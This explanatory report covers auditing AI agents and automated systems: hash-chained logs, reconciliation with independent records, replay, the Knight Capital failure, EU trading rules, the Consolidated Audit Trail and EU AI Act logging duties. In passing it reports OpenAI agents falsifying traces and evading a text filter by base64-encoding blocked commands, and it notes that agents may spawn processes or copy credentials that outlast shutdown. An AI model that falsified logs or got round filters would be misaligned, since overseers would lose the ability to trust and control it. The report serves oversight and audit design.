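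The format has two gaps. It starts a new chain for each session, so someone could delete a whole session without breaking a link. To prevent this, the shop would need to chain the sessions together or store each session's final hash elsewhere. The format also lets an operator erase a record for privacy reasons and leave a "tombstone" containing the original hash, so that checking software accepts the break. A dishonest operator could remove an embarrassing refund this way, so the auditor should match every tombstone to a genuine deletion request.

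*Agent Audit Trail* is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not itself a standard, and its "Standards Track" label describes the status Sharif wants for it. When he submitted the first version in March 2026, the IETF listed it without a stream, meaning that no IETF body had taken it on. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless he replaces it, and the IETF says that people should cite such drafts only as work in progress.

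*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a competing format. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on agent auditing, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to record events automatically, but it does not prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

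### False entries and missing ones

Signatures and hashes can't prove that a log matches what an agent actually did, although slides for an IETF meeting promote Birkholz and colleagues' format as "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". If the refund agent records that M. Osei approved a payment that M. Osei never saw, the chain will preserve the false approval. The traces that OpenAI's agents falsified could have passed the same checks.

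A chain also can't reveal an action that was never recorded in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals, because an agent that bypasses the gateway also bypasses the recorder. The paper suggests running the gateway on hardware that can prove which code it is running, which would make a bypass harder, but does not implement this.

Records that the agent does not control can expose both false and missing entries. Four would be useful to the shop's auditor.

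| Independent record | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment processor's books | The amount, card and time of each refund | Whether anyone approved it |
| Approval system's log | Who approved which payment, and when | Whether they understood the request |
| Database's change log | Which order records changed, and through which account | What the agent only read |
| Network log | Which outside addresses the agent's machine contacted | What it sent, if the traffic was encrypted |

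A mismatch between the log and the processor's books can have an innocent explanation. The processor may date a refund made at 23:59 to the next day, or the agent may have logged a retry as a second refund. Matching is easier if both records carry the same reference number. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes passing a shared identifier along with each request. The identifier would also make it easier for the companies involved to track a customer across services, so the paper suggests encrypting it for the auditor or using a different identifier for each service.

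In their design, each outside service records the request it received, regardless of what the agent reports. They concede that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

An operator can also collect independent records inside its own systems. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes three monitors that log the agent's tool calls, its shell commands, and any files it creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but cannot change them. After each session, software checks whether the logged actions appear in the agent's own account and whether the actions in that account appear in the logs, then scores how well the two agree.

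The comparison can catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its tool call specified Ashburn. It can miss other discrepancies because the file monitor does not log files that the agent only reads. One hidden payment among 10,000 matching calls would also hardly change the score. Vispute and Kadam had planned an evaluation but had not yet reported full results. All three monitors run on the operator's machines, so they help much less against a dishonest operator than against an unreliable agent.

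No independent record can confirm why an agent acted. Vispute and Kadam imagine two investigations of a database failure. In both, the agent checks whether the database is accepting connections, and the tool calls and results are identical. In one, it runs the check because it is working through every possible cause in order, and in the other because it has recognised a code in the error message. Reconciliation can disprove a written explanation that contradicts the actions, but an explanation that fits them may still be wrong.

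### Reconstructing a decision and replaying it

An auditor reconstructs a decision by using the records to establish what the agent saw and did, and which rules and approvals applied. Replaying a decision means running the agent again on the same case and comparing the outcomes. An auditor can often reconstruct a decision without being able to replay it.

By the time of the audit, the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. The data may have changed too. Order 55102 now shows a £180 refund, so the agent would probably refuse to pay again. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. If an agent has a 95% chance of repeating each step of a ten-step case, it will repeat the whole case only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

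Randomness makes rare mistakes especially hard to reproduce. If the agent makes a particular mistake in 5% of runs, an auditor needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same formula that gives the auditor's sample of 59. A replay with a different result is therefore poor evidence that the log is false, and a matching result doesn't prove that the log is true, since the agent may have reached it for a different reason.

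Vispute and Kadam distinguish three kinds of replay. "Narrate" steps through the saved record without running anything, so it is a form of reconstruction. "Live" carries out the original plan again on current systems, so the refund agent could pay the customer twice. "Mock" runs a model on the old case but feeds it the saved tool results. This would suit the shop's reruns of old cases after it changes models. But if the new model looks up something that the old one did not, there is no saved result to give it.

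An auditor needs only a reconstruction to check whether the £180 refund complied with the policy. Replay is more useful to engineers who have changed the agent's instructions and want to know whether it would now escalate the case.

To reconstruct a decision, the shop must save:

- the customer's request and the information the agent retrieved, in full;
- every tool call with its exact inputs, result and time;
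- the versions of the agent, model, instructions and policy;
- the permissions in force, and each approval with the prompt that the supervisor saw;
- the independent records, and the hashes and public keys needed to check the log.

To replay it, the shop must also save or keep access to:

- the exact model, or a provider's commitment to keep that version available;
- everything the model received, in the original order;
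- the settings that control randomness, including the random seed if the provider offers one;
- the agent's code and tools in a form that still runs;
- a copy of the data as it was, or the saved tool results.

A hash can confirm that a saved document or program is the original, but nobody can recover the document or program from it, so hashes alone are not enough for either purpose. *Agent Flight Recorder* keeps the contents of events in a separate store. If the operator loses that store and has no copy, the published hash proves only that a log existed. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit trail and leaves the operator to keep them elsewhere if it needs them.

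Storage costs are unlikely to be the obstacle. Vispute and Kadam estimate from a simplified example that full snapshots of a ten-step investigation take about 560 kilobytes. At that size, the refund agent's 5,000 weekly cases would need about 146 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Privacy is a better reason to limit what the shop keeps, because full records include customers' messages and payment details. Keeping only hashes would not fully protect this data. Someone who knew every other detail of a refund could try all 50,000 possible amounts up to £500 until one produced the same hash, although Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the data. The shop would do better to encrypt the full records, restrict who can read them, and set a deletion date that leaves enough time for complaints and audits.

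## Knight Capital and the records required of trading algorithms

On 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital mistakenly sent millions of stock orders, and the company lost more than $460 million. Nobody had tampered with Knight's records, and its systems had emailed staff about the fault 97 times before the market opened, but nobody acted on the emails.

Most of what outsiders know comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the company. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

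### The morning of 1 August

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems, an automated router called SMARS, received customers' orders (parent orders), split them into smaller child orders, and sent those to exchanges and other venues.

The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the order was full. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

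| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages, and a technician misses one of the router's eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins to send emails that name the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Seven servers handle the new orders correctly, and the eighth sends child orders without stopping |
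| 9:30 to about 10:15 a.m. | Technicians look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which sets off Power Peg there too |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The unwanted orders end |

The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

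The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct market access to control the risks of that access. Knight also had to pay for an independent consultant who had access to its files and staff and could not be dismissed without the SEC's approval, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had no such powers.

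### The server that nobody checked

Knight had no control to ensure that new code reached every server. It had no written installation procedure for the router and did not require a second technician to check the work. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

Sampling the router's July orders would not have revealed the fault, because the new programme had not started and presumably no live order had yet triggered the old code. An auditor could have learned more by sampling past installations. If the auditor had found no evidence of a second check in ten of them, he or she could have reported the gap months earlier.

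Knight's periodic reviews never covered how staff installed code or what old code remained on the servers. Its first assessment under the market access rule mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it was unlikely to reveal missing ones. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data left over from a weekend exercise to quote live prices on the Monday. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

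A continuous audit could have compared the code on all eight servers every night, using the hashes that tamper-evident logs rely on. Servers are supposed to differ during an installation, so the audit would need the installation schedule and would report any server that still differed after the last stage. Sampling has no advantage with only eight servers, since checking two at random would have found the missed one only a quarter of the time. An escalation procedure would not have helped at this point, because nothing had raised an alert.

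### The emails before the market opened

A different group of orders, which customers had marked for trading before the market opened, triggered the emails. Knight's system sent about one email a minute for an hour and a half. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not read them.

Sampling could have worked at Knight, because each of the 97 emails named both the router and the old function, but only if someone had read one that morning. An auditor who sampled August's messages in September would have found the cause too late to prevent the loss.

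A continuous audit would have done better if it had a rule that flagged any error from a retired function. Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so this rule would presumably have raised an alert at 8:01. Someone with authority would still have had to receive it. Knight's messages went to a group, where each person can easily assume that someone else is responding. If nobody had acknowledged the alert within ten minutes, the software could have paged a named manager, who would have had 79 minutes before the market opened.

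The manager might still have misunderstood the emails, because "Power Peg disabled" could sound reassuring to someone who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg. The SEC cautiously calls the emails a potential opportunity to find and fix the fault. It does not say how many other automated messages Knight's staff received. If they received thousands a day, Knight would have needed to rank the messages before anyone could sensibly read them, as the researchers did with alarms at Siemens.

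### Forty-five minutes without a procedure

Once the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

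If Knight's unwanted positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered almost immediately. Knight had an automatic cap on order prices, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer orders 500 shares, the software should stop sending child orders once they have bought 500. Vasarhelyi's continuity equations for telephone billing work similarly. Another part of Knight's order system had already detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

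A small random sample would have been enough to detect the fault. If an eighth of the new programme's orders went to the eighth server, 23 orders drawn at random would have had a 95% chance of including a faulty one. The faulty orders were common, unlike Anthropic's six test runs, so the difficulty was detecting them quickly enough. By the time a reviewer had read 23 orders, the staff watching the screen would already have known about the problem.

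The staff had no procedure that told them when to disconnect the router. They tried to find the cause during live trading, and one of their attempts made the problem worse. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. Disconnecting first would have lost Knight some business, but surely much less than that. An auditor could have tested this in advance by running a drill and timing how long staff took to stop the router. OpenAI had a similar delay in September 2026, when it took two and a half hours to stop an agent that a person was already reviewing.

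### What EU rules now require

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must set limits on how many securities the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and how many venues it uses. The European Commission wants cautious limits and closer monitoring during deployment, so that firms can find out whether the algorithm behaves as expected in a live market. Britain kept the limits after leaving the EU, in the handbook of its financial conduct regulator, the FCA.

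The firm must monitor trading in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of an event. In the companion rules for trading venues (on EUR-Lex), the Commission argues that slower alerts would not be effective. The firm must act on an alert as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. It must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Separate articles require the firm to check orders before sending them and to have a "kill functionality" for cancelling outstanding orders in an emergency.

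At Knight, an alert within five seconds would have arrived when the unwanted positions stood at about $12 million, again assuming they grew at a steady rate. The alert rule concerns unexpected trading, so it might not have covered the emails, which reported an internal error before the main trading began.

The EU regulation also requires a yearly self-assessment and a validation report, which would have been a weaker safeguard for Knight. The American rule already required a yearly review and a certificate from the chief executive. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, five months before the failure. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and he did not notice the difference. The EU regulation lists criteria that each firm must assess, which probably makes it harder to overlook a whole subject such as software installation,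 but the firm still assesses itself.

EU law also requires high-frequency traders to keep time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. Trading venues and their members must synchronise their clocks. Regulators can use these records to compare what different firms did without relying on any one firm's account.

### Following one order across four firms

American brokers and exchanges send their records to a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the SEC ordered it after the 2010 "flash crash", in which share indices briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Before the CAT, regulators had to merge records from many sources and sometimes could not link two records because the sources shared no suitable field. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit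 Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes that work as slow and error-prone. The SEC adopted the CAT rule two weeks before Knight's failure, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, 12 years later.

In a hypothetical example, a customer asks Broker A to buy 500 shares. Broker A sends the order to Broker B, which splits it between two exchanges.

| Reported time | Firm | Event | Firm's order number | Number received with the order |
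|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04:07.120 | Broker A | Receives the customer's order for 500 shares | A-771 | None |
| 10:04:07.135 | Broker A | Sends the order to Broker B | A-771 | |
| 10:04:07.129 | Broker B | Receives the order | B-302 | A-771 |
| 10:04:07.141 | Broker B | Sends 300 shares to Exchange X and 200 to Exchange Y | B-302-1 and B-302-2 | |
| 10:04:07.150 | Exchange X | Completes the purchase of 300 shares | X-9914 | B-302-1 |
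| 10:04:07.152 | Exchange Y | Completes the purchase of 200 shares | Y-4420 | B-302-2 |

Each firm reports its own number and the one it received, so the CAT can link A-771 to B-302 and then to both purchases. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain". The CAT then gives every event in the chain the same identifier, so a regulator can find the whole history in one search. In a case like Knight's, one parent order would lead to thousands of trades, and the error would be obvious.

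According to the reported times, Broker B received the order 6 milliseconds before Broker A sent it. That is impossible, so Broker B's clock must be at least 6 milliseconds behind Broker A's. The order numbers still show which event came first.

Order numbers don't show which of two events came first if the events belong to different orders. Suppose Firm C's records show that it bought the same share for itself at 10:04:07.130, ten milliseconds after Broker A recorded receiving the customer's order. A regulator might suspect front-running, which means trading ahead of an order one knows is coming. But if each firm's clock can be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, Firm C may have bought before the order existed. The recorded times would have to be more than 100 milliseconds apart for the regulator to be sure which event came first. CNA reports that the SEC has used CAT data in the prosecution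 of an alleged $47 million front-running scheme.

Trading firms want accurate clocks for their own purposes too. In a filing published in the Federal Register (2026), an exchange proposed a clock service because its members had asked for more precise synchronisation.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would not have stopped Knight, because it helps regulators investigate trading afterward. According to Mondaq's *A Leaner CAT For 2026*, linking the records followed a four-day timeline when the system's operators looked for savings in 2025. They considered reducing it to two days but dropped the idea after industry groups warned that the original savings package would be burdensome.

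### Objections to the Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. Most of the increase seems to have come from the volume of trading data. The 2016 plan's forecast was about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are comparable, as the SEC treats them, the cost per million fell from about $3.80 to $1.60 while the total more than quadrupled. These figures exclude what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their reports.

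In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, blames governance for much of the overspending and complains of insular decisions by the exchanges and other industry bodies that run the system. In 2023, it also objected to a plan for brokers to pay two-thirds of the cost, arguing that its members should pay half.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding order because it found the order's division of costs arbitrary. The ruling left the CAT itself in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement. Under it, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the cost, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, so brokers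 still pay two-thirds. Within days, the American Securities Association, a trade group that had brought the earlier case, went back to court.

Privacy critics object to collecting the data at all. SIFMA warned in 2023 that the CAT would hold personal information on every retail brokerage customer in America. The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues in *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) that Congress never authorised the CAT.

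The SEC has responded mainly by reducing what the CAT collects and what it costs. In 2020 it allowed the exchanges to stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it extended this to Americans' names, addresses and birth years, and in January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the old data. The SEC says its changes have helped cut projected running costs by more than $100 million a year. The exchanges approved a budget of about $156 million for 2026, still nearly three times the original estimate. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) notes that further savings approved in March include keeping data for a shorter time, which could hamper investigators who learn of a problem late.

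The CAT still assigns each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers and ask a broker for the name when they need it. This seems a reasonable compromise because most surveillance does not need names, but it does not satisfy the firms that object to regulators doing any tracking of customers across brokers.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as before. The proposal would change who controls the system more than who ultimately pays for it. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which would probably pass them on to brokers and investors.

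The SEC's proposal would also replace the current limits on reporting errors with a duty to correct them and to maintain written procedures, which each firm would review every year. An outsider can check an error rate more easily than a procedure, so this change may be a step backwards. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The SEC's chairman said he expected the transition to last until late 2027, in a letter that Markets Media published in August as *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (Atkins, 2026).

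### From orders to language-model agents

A stock-market order has standard fields, such as the share, the quantity and the price, and brokers and exchanges can only receive, forward, change, cancel or execute it. Software can therefore check every order with simple arithmetic. Similarly, the shop can compare the amount its refund agent paid with the amount claimed, just as Knight could have compared shares bought with shares ordered.

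A coding agent is much harder to check this way, because it writes its own commands and can achieve the same result with many different ones. The OpenAI agents got past a text filter by rewriting blocked commands in base64. Knight's router could send bad orders but could not look for a way around a limit. An agent's operator would do better to limit effects, such as the number of files deleted or outside addresses contacted, and to enforce those limits where the agent cannot change them. Before deployment, the operator could set limits, similar to those in the EU regulation, on how many customers the agent may deal with, how much it may spend and which outside services it may use.

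Deployment checks for trading algorithms can be applied to software agents almost unchanged. A company that runs 50 copies of an agent can check every night that each copy's model version, instructions, tools and permissions match the approved set. It should also remove tools that the agent no longer needs, since an unused tool poses the same kind of risk as Knight's leftover code.

Stopping an agent can be more complicated than stopping a trading algorithm. Cancelling Knight's outstanding orders would have prevented further purchases, though Knight would still have owned the shares it had bought. An agent may have started other agents, copied credentials or left instructions on another machine, and all of these can outlast the original process. The operator needs a list of what to shut down and which credentials to revoke, and should practise using it.

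How fast an alert must arrive depends on how quickly harm builds up. An alert after 15 minutes would be fast enough for many office tasks, but at Knight's average rate of loss, that delay would have cost about $150 million. A company could set a different alert deadline for each tool and require advance approval for irreversible actions, such as publishing a secret.

Shared identifiers would also help when an agent's work passes through several companies, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. The SEC could require every broker and exchange to use one format, but companies are free to ignore Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal. Privacy would also be harder to protect in agent logs. The SEC could remove names from the CAT by deleting a few fields and still follow the orders. In an agent's log, names and private details can appear anywhere in a customer's message or a retrieved document, and removing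 them may also remove the evidence of why the agent acted.

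## What the EU AI Act lets regulators ask of logs

The EU's AI Act leaves companies to decide most of what an agent's log contains, whereas brokers have to report specified details of every stock order. The 2024 Act requires logs only from the AI systems it classes as high-risk, and it gives regulators access to those logs. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text.

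### Which agents are high-risk

The Act doesn't mention agents by name, so an agent's classification depends on its job. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples such as scoring credit applications, filtering CVs, deciding who gets healthcare benefits and triaging emergency calls. Annex I covers AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices.

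The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunds are not among the listed uses. Most coding agents would also fall outside the list. An agent that does have a listed use can still be exempt if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. According to Help Net Security, this exemption would be hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself. A credit-scoring agent couldn't use it anyway, because the 2024 text excludes systems that profile people from the exemption.

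The logging duties do not begin until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The July amendment delayed them by 16 and 12 months, respectively. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. Under a transition rule in the 2024 text, systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so some older credit-scoring systems may not need these logs for years.

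### Three purposes for the log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name, to monitor it after sale;
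- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 12 doesn't list the model version as a required field, but an auditor would struggle to identify such a change from a log that omits it.

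Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale by actively collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Deployers may supply some of this data. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests using the log to detect drift. A provider whose credit agent serves 30 shops could compare their refusal rates each month and investigate if the rates rise at all of them after an update.

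### A refusal questioned eight months later

In a hypothetical case, the shop starts selling furniture on credit to customers in Ireland. It buys a credit-scoring agent from a software company, which runs the agent on its own servers and uses a language model from a third company. The software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. The Act covers the shop even if it has no office in the EU, because it uses the agent's output there.

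On 10 January 2028 the agent refuses a customer €1,500 of credit for a sofa. On 11 September she complains to the Irish authority that supervises such systems. Under the Act she can also ask the shop to explain the decision, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer. For the January refusal, the six-month minimum ended on 10 July, two months before the complaint.

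| Record | Who probably holds it | Position after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tool calls, score and decision | Provider, and the shop if it exported a copy | Past the six-month minimum, so possibly deleted |
| The model's input and any written reasoning | Provider or model company, if either saved it | The Act doesn't clearly require anyone to have saved it |
| The customer's application and the refusal letter | Shop | Depends on credit and data-protection law |
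| The credit bureau's record of the agent's query | Credit bureau | Outside the AI Act's logging duties |
| An employee's review of the refusal | Shop | The Act requires human oversight, but not a record of each review |
| Technical documentation, including test results | Provider | The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market |

The technical documentation, which is kept the longest, shows how the agent was supposed to work, but not what it did in January. The credit bureau's record may be more useful. If the agent looked up a different person with the same name, the bureau's log would show the mistake even after the provider had deleted its own log.

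The provider could still be in breach if it had deleted the log on 11 July. Six months is only the minimum, and the authority could argue that an appropriate period for credit decisions must give customers enough time to discover a problem and complain. The provider could reply that the Act does not specify a longer period. Nobody can be sure how regulators will resolve this until they have handled some cases.

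A bank that deployed the agent would have to keep the logs with its other records under financial services law, which often requires much longer retention. The evidence available to the customer could therefore depend on whether she applied to a bank or a shop, even though the same agent made the decision.

### Who has to hand over the log

Under article 21, an authority that gives its reasons can require a provider to supply documents that demonstrate compliance and to give access to the automatic logs the provider controls. Deployers must also cooperate with authorities, but article 21's rule on access to logs applies to providers. An authority investigating the January refusal would probably approach both companies.

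Control matters because the agent runs on the provider's servers. The shop may have no log of its own and may lose access to the provider's when their contract ends. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns customers against relying only on a supplier to keep logs, because a system often outlasts the contract. The Act requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect and store the logs. A careful shop would also require a nightly export in the contract, so that it has a copy before any dispute.

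The model company is not the provider of the credit agent, so article 19 doesn't apply to anything it stored. The provider and the model company must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. That agreement could include saving traces, but the Act doesn't list traces.

The shop can also become the provider unintentionally. If it uses a general-purpose office agent to decide who gets credit, it has changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, and article 25 gives it the provider's duties. The original supplier must normally help with documents and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The shop could then have to keep technical documentation for software it did not write available to the authority for ten years.

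The July amendment gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of most agents made by the same company as their model. The office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities still supervise an independent deployer, so the AI Office could examine the provider's log while the Irish authority examines the shop's.

The maximum fine for breaching most of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a fine doesn't restore a deleted log, and if nobody can establish what the agent did in January, the verdict on the customer's complaint is what Nian and colleagues call "undecidable".

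### Reporting a serious incident

A single mistaken refusal is probably not a "serious incident" under the Act. The term covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the agent refused people because of their ethnic origin, the shop would probably have a serious incident to report.

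A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The deployer must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk.

Article 73 of the 2024 text sets the provider's deadlines for reporting an incident. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. If the deployer can't reach the provider, these rules apply to the deployer.

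All the deadlines start when a company becomes aware of the incident. A provider that checks its logs once a year could therefore report a ten-month-old incident on time, although the authority might ask whether its monitoring met article 72.

The provider must also investigate, but before telling the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This prevents it from retraining the credit agent before anyone has tested the version that refused the customers. The rule protects the system but doesn't expressly mention logs. A program that deletes old log entries every night could destroy evidence without changing the agent, so the provider and the shop should both switch off such deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

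### What the Act leaves open

The Act lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for the credit agent's log. An entry that reads "application 8812, score 412, refused" would be an automatic record of an event, but it would hardly help an authority find out why the score was 412.

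*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy article 12 where people and AI work together. It points out that many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the shop's case, an employee might have confirmed the refusal two seconds after it appeared on the screen. An escalation record would show how quickly the employee confirmed it, so the argument is convincing about what an auditor needs. Its reading of the law is less certain, because article 12 doesn't specify whether a person's review counts as a relevant event for systems other than biometric ones.

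The Act also does not mention the model's written reasoning. The customer's right to an explanation gives the shop a reason to record the main grounds for each refusal, such as a missed payment in 2026. Those grounds are easier to check against other records than several pages of a model's reasoning.

Article 12 does not require tamper evidence such as hash chains. Article 15 requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance, but this does little to stop a provider from editing its own log. An article in Help Net Security argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. Its author is building a product that signs agents' logs. The claim goes too far, because an unsigned entry is still useful if it matches the credit bureau's record, but the warning is fair where the provider's log is the only evidence.

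The Act requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, but it doesn't require anyone to review every log entry or to review entries within a set time. If the instructions allow it, the shop could have software test every refusal within a minute, or have an employee read 60 refusals each quarter. EU trading firms, by contrast, must generate alerts within five seconds.

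### Draft standards for logging

The final text of article 12 does not require logs to follow recognised standards, although some proposals for agent logs state that it does. The claim seems to come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which included that requirement.

A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their method works.

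The European draft standard is prEN 18229-1. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, published the version sent to their national members for comment in May 2026, as *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, an overview from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, the draft covers how to choose events by risk, what to log for monitoring by providers and deployers, and what the instructions must say. It refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for guidance on the logging itself.

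ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. It sets out common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information. Smith (2026) reported on 5 June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had reached the final-draft stage and that neither standard was finished. ISO has since listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work remaining. The German standards body DIN dates it 2026 but still describes the European version as a final draft. An earlier record in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned date for European publication, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

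A provider that starts work now can't be sure which fields the European standard will require, but it can record the same kinds of detail as the refund agent's log and change the format later.

### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

A credit agent's log contains income, debts and perhaps messages that mention an illness or a divorce. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Under the AI Act, data-protection law can override the six-month minimum. But a company would probably struggle to justify deleting a log in the third month under the GDPR, because the GDPR allows companies to keep data that another law requires them to keep. After six months, the company has to justify keeping the log any longer by the system's purpose.

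The case for keeping logs longer is that many problems come to light late. Anthropic learned in August 2026 of an intrusion from January, and a customer may suspect discrimination only after hearing that her neighbours had similar refusals. Deletion also usually favours the company, since the customer has no copy of the log. But each extra month of storage gives thieves more to steal and employees more to misuse, and all customers bear this risk even though most will never complain.

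Sampling is only a partial compromise. If the shop makes 20,000 credit decisions a year, it could keep complete records of 1,000 chosen at random and delete the rest after six months. An auditor who found no breaches of the lending policy in the 1,000 could conclude, by the rule of three, that the breach rate was probably below 0.3%. But if a customer complained in the eighth month after her decision, there would be only a one-in-20 chance that the shop still had her record.

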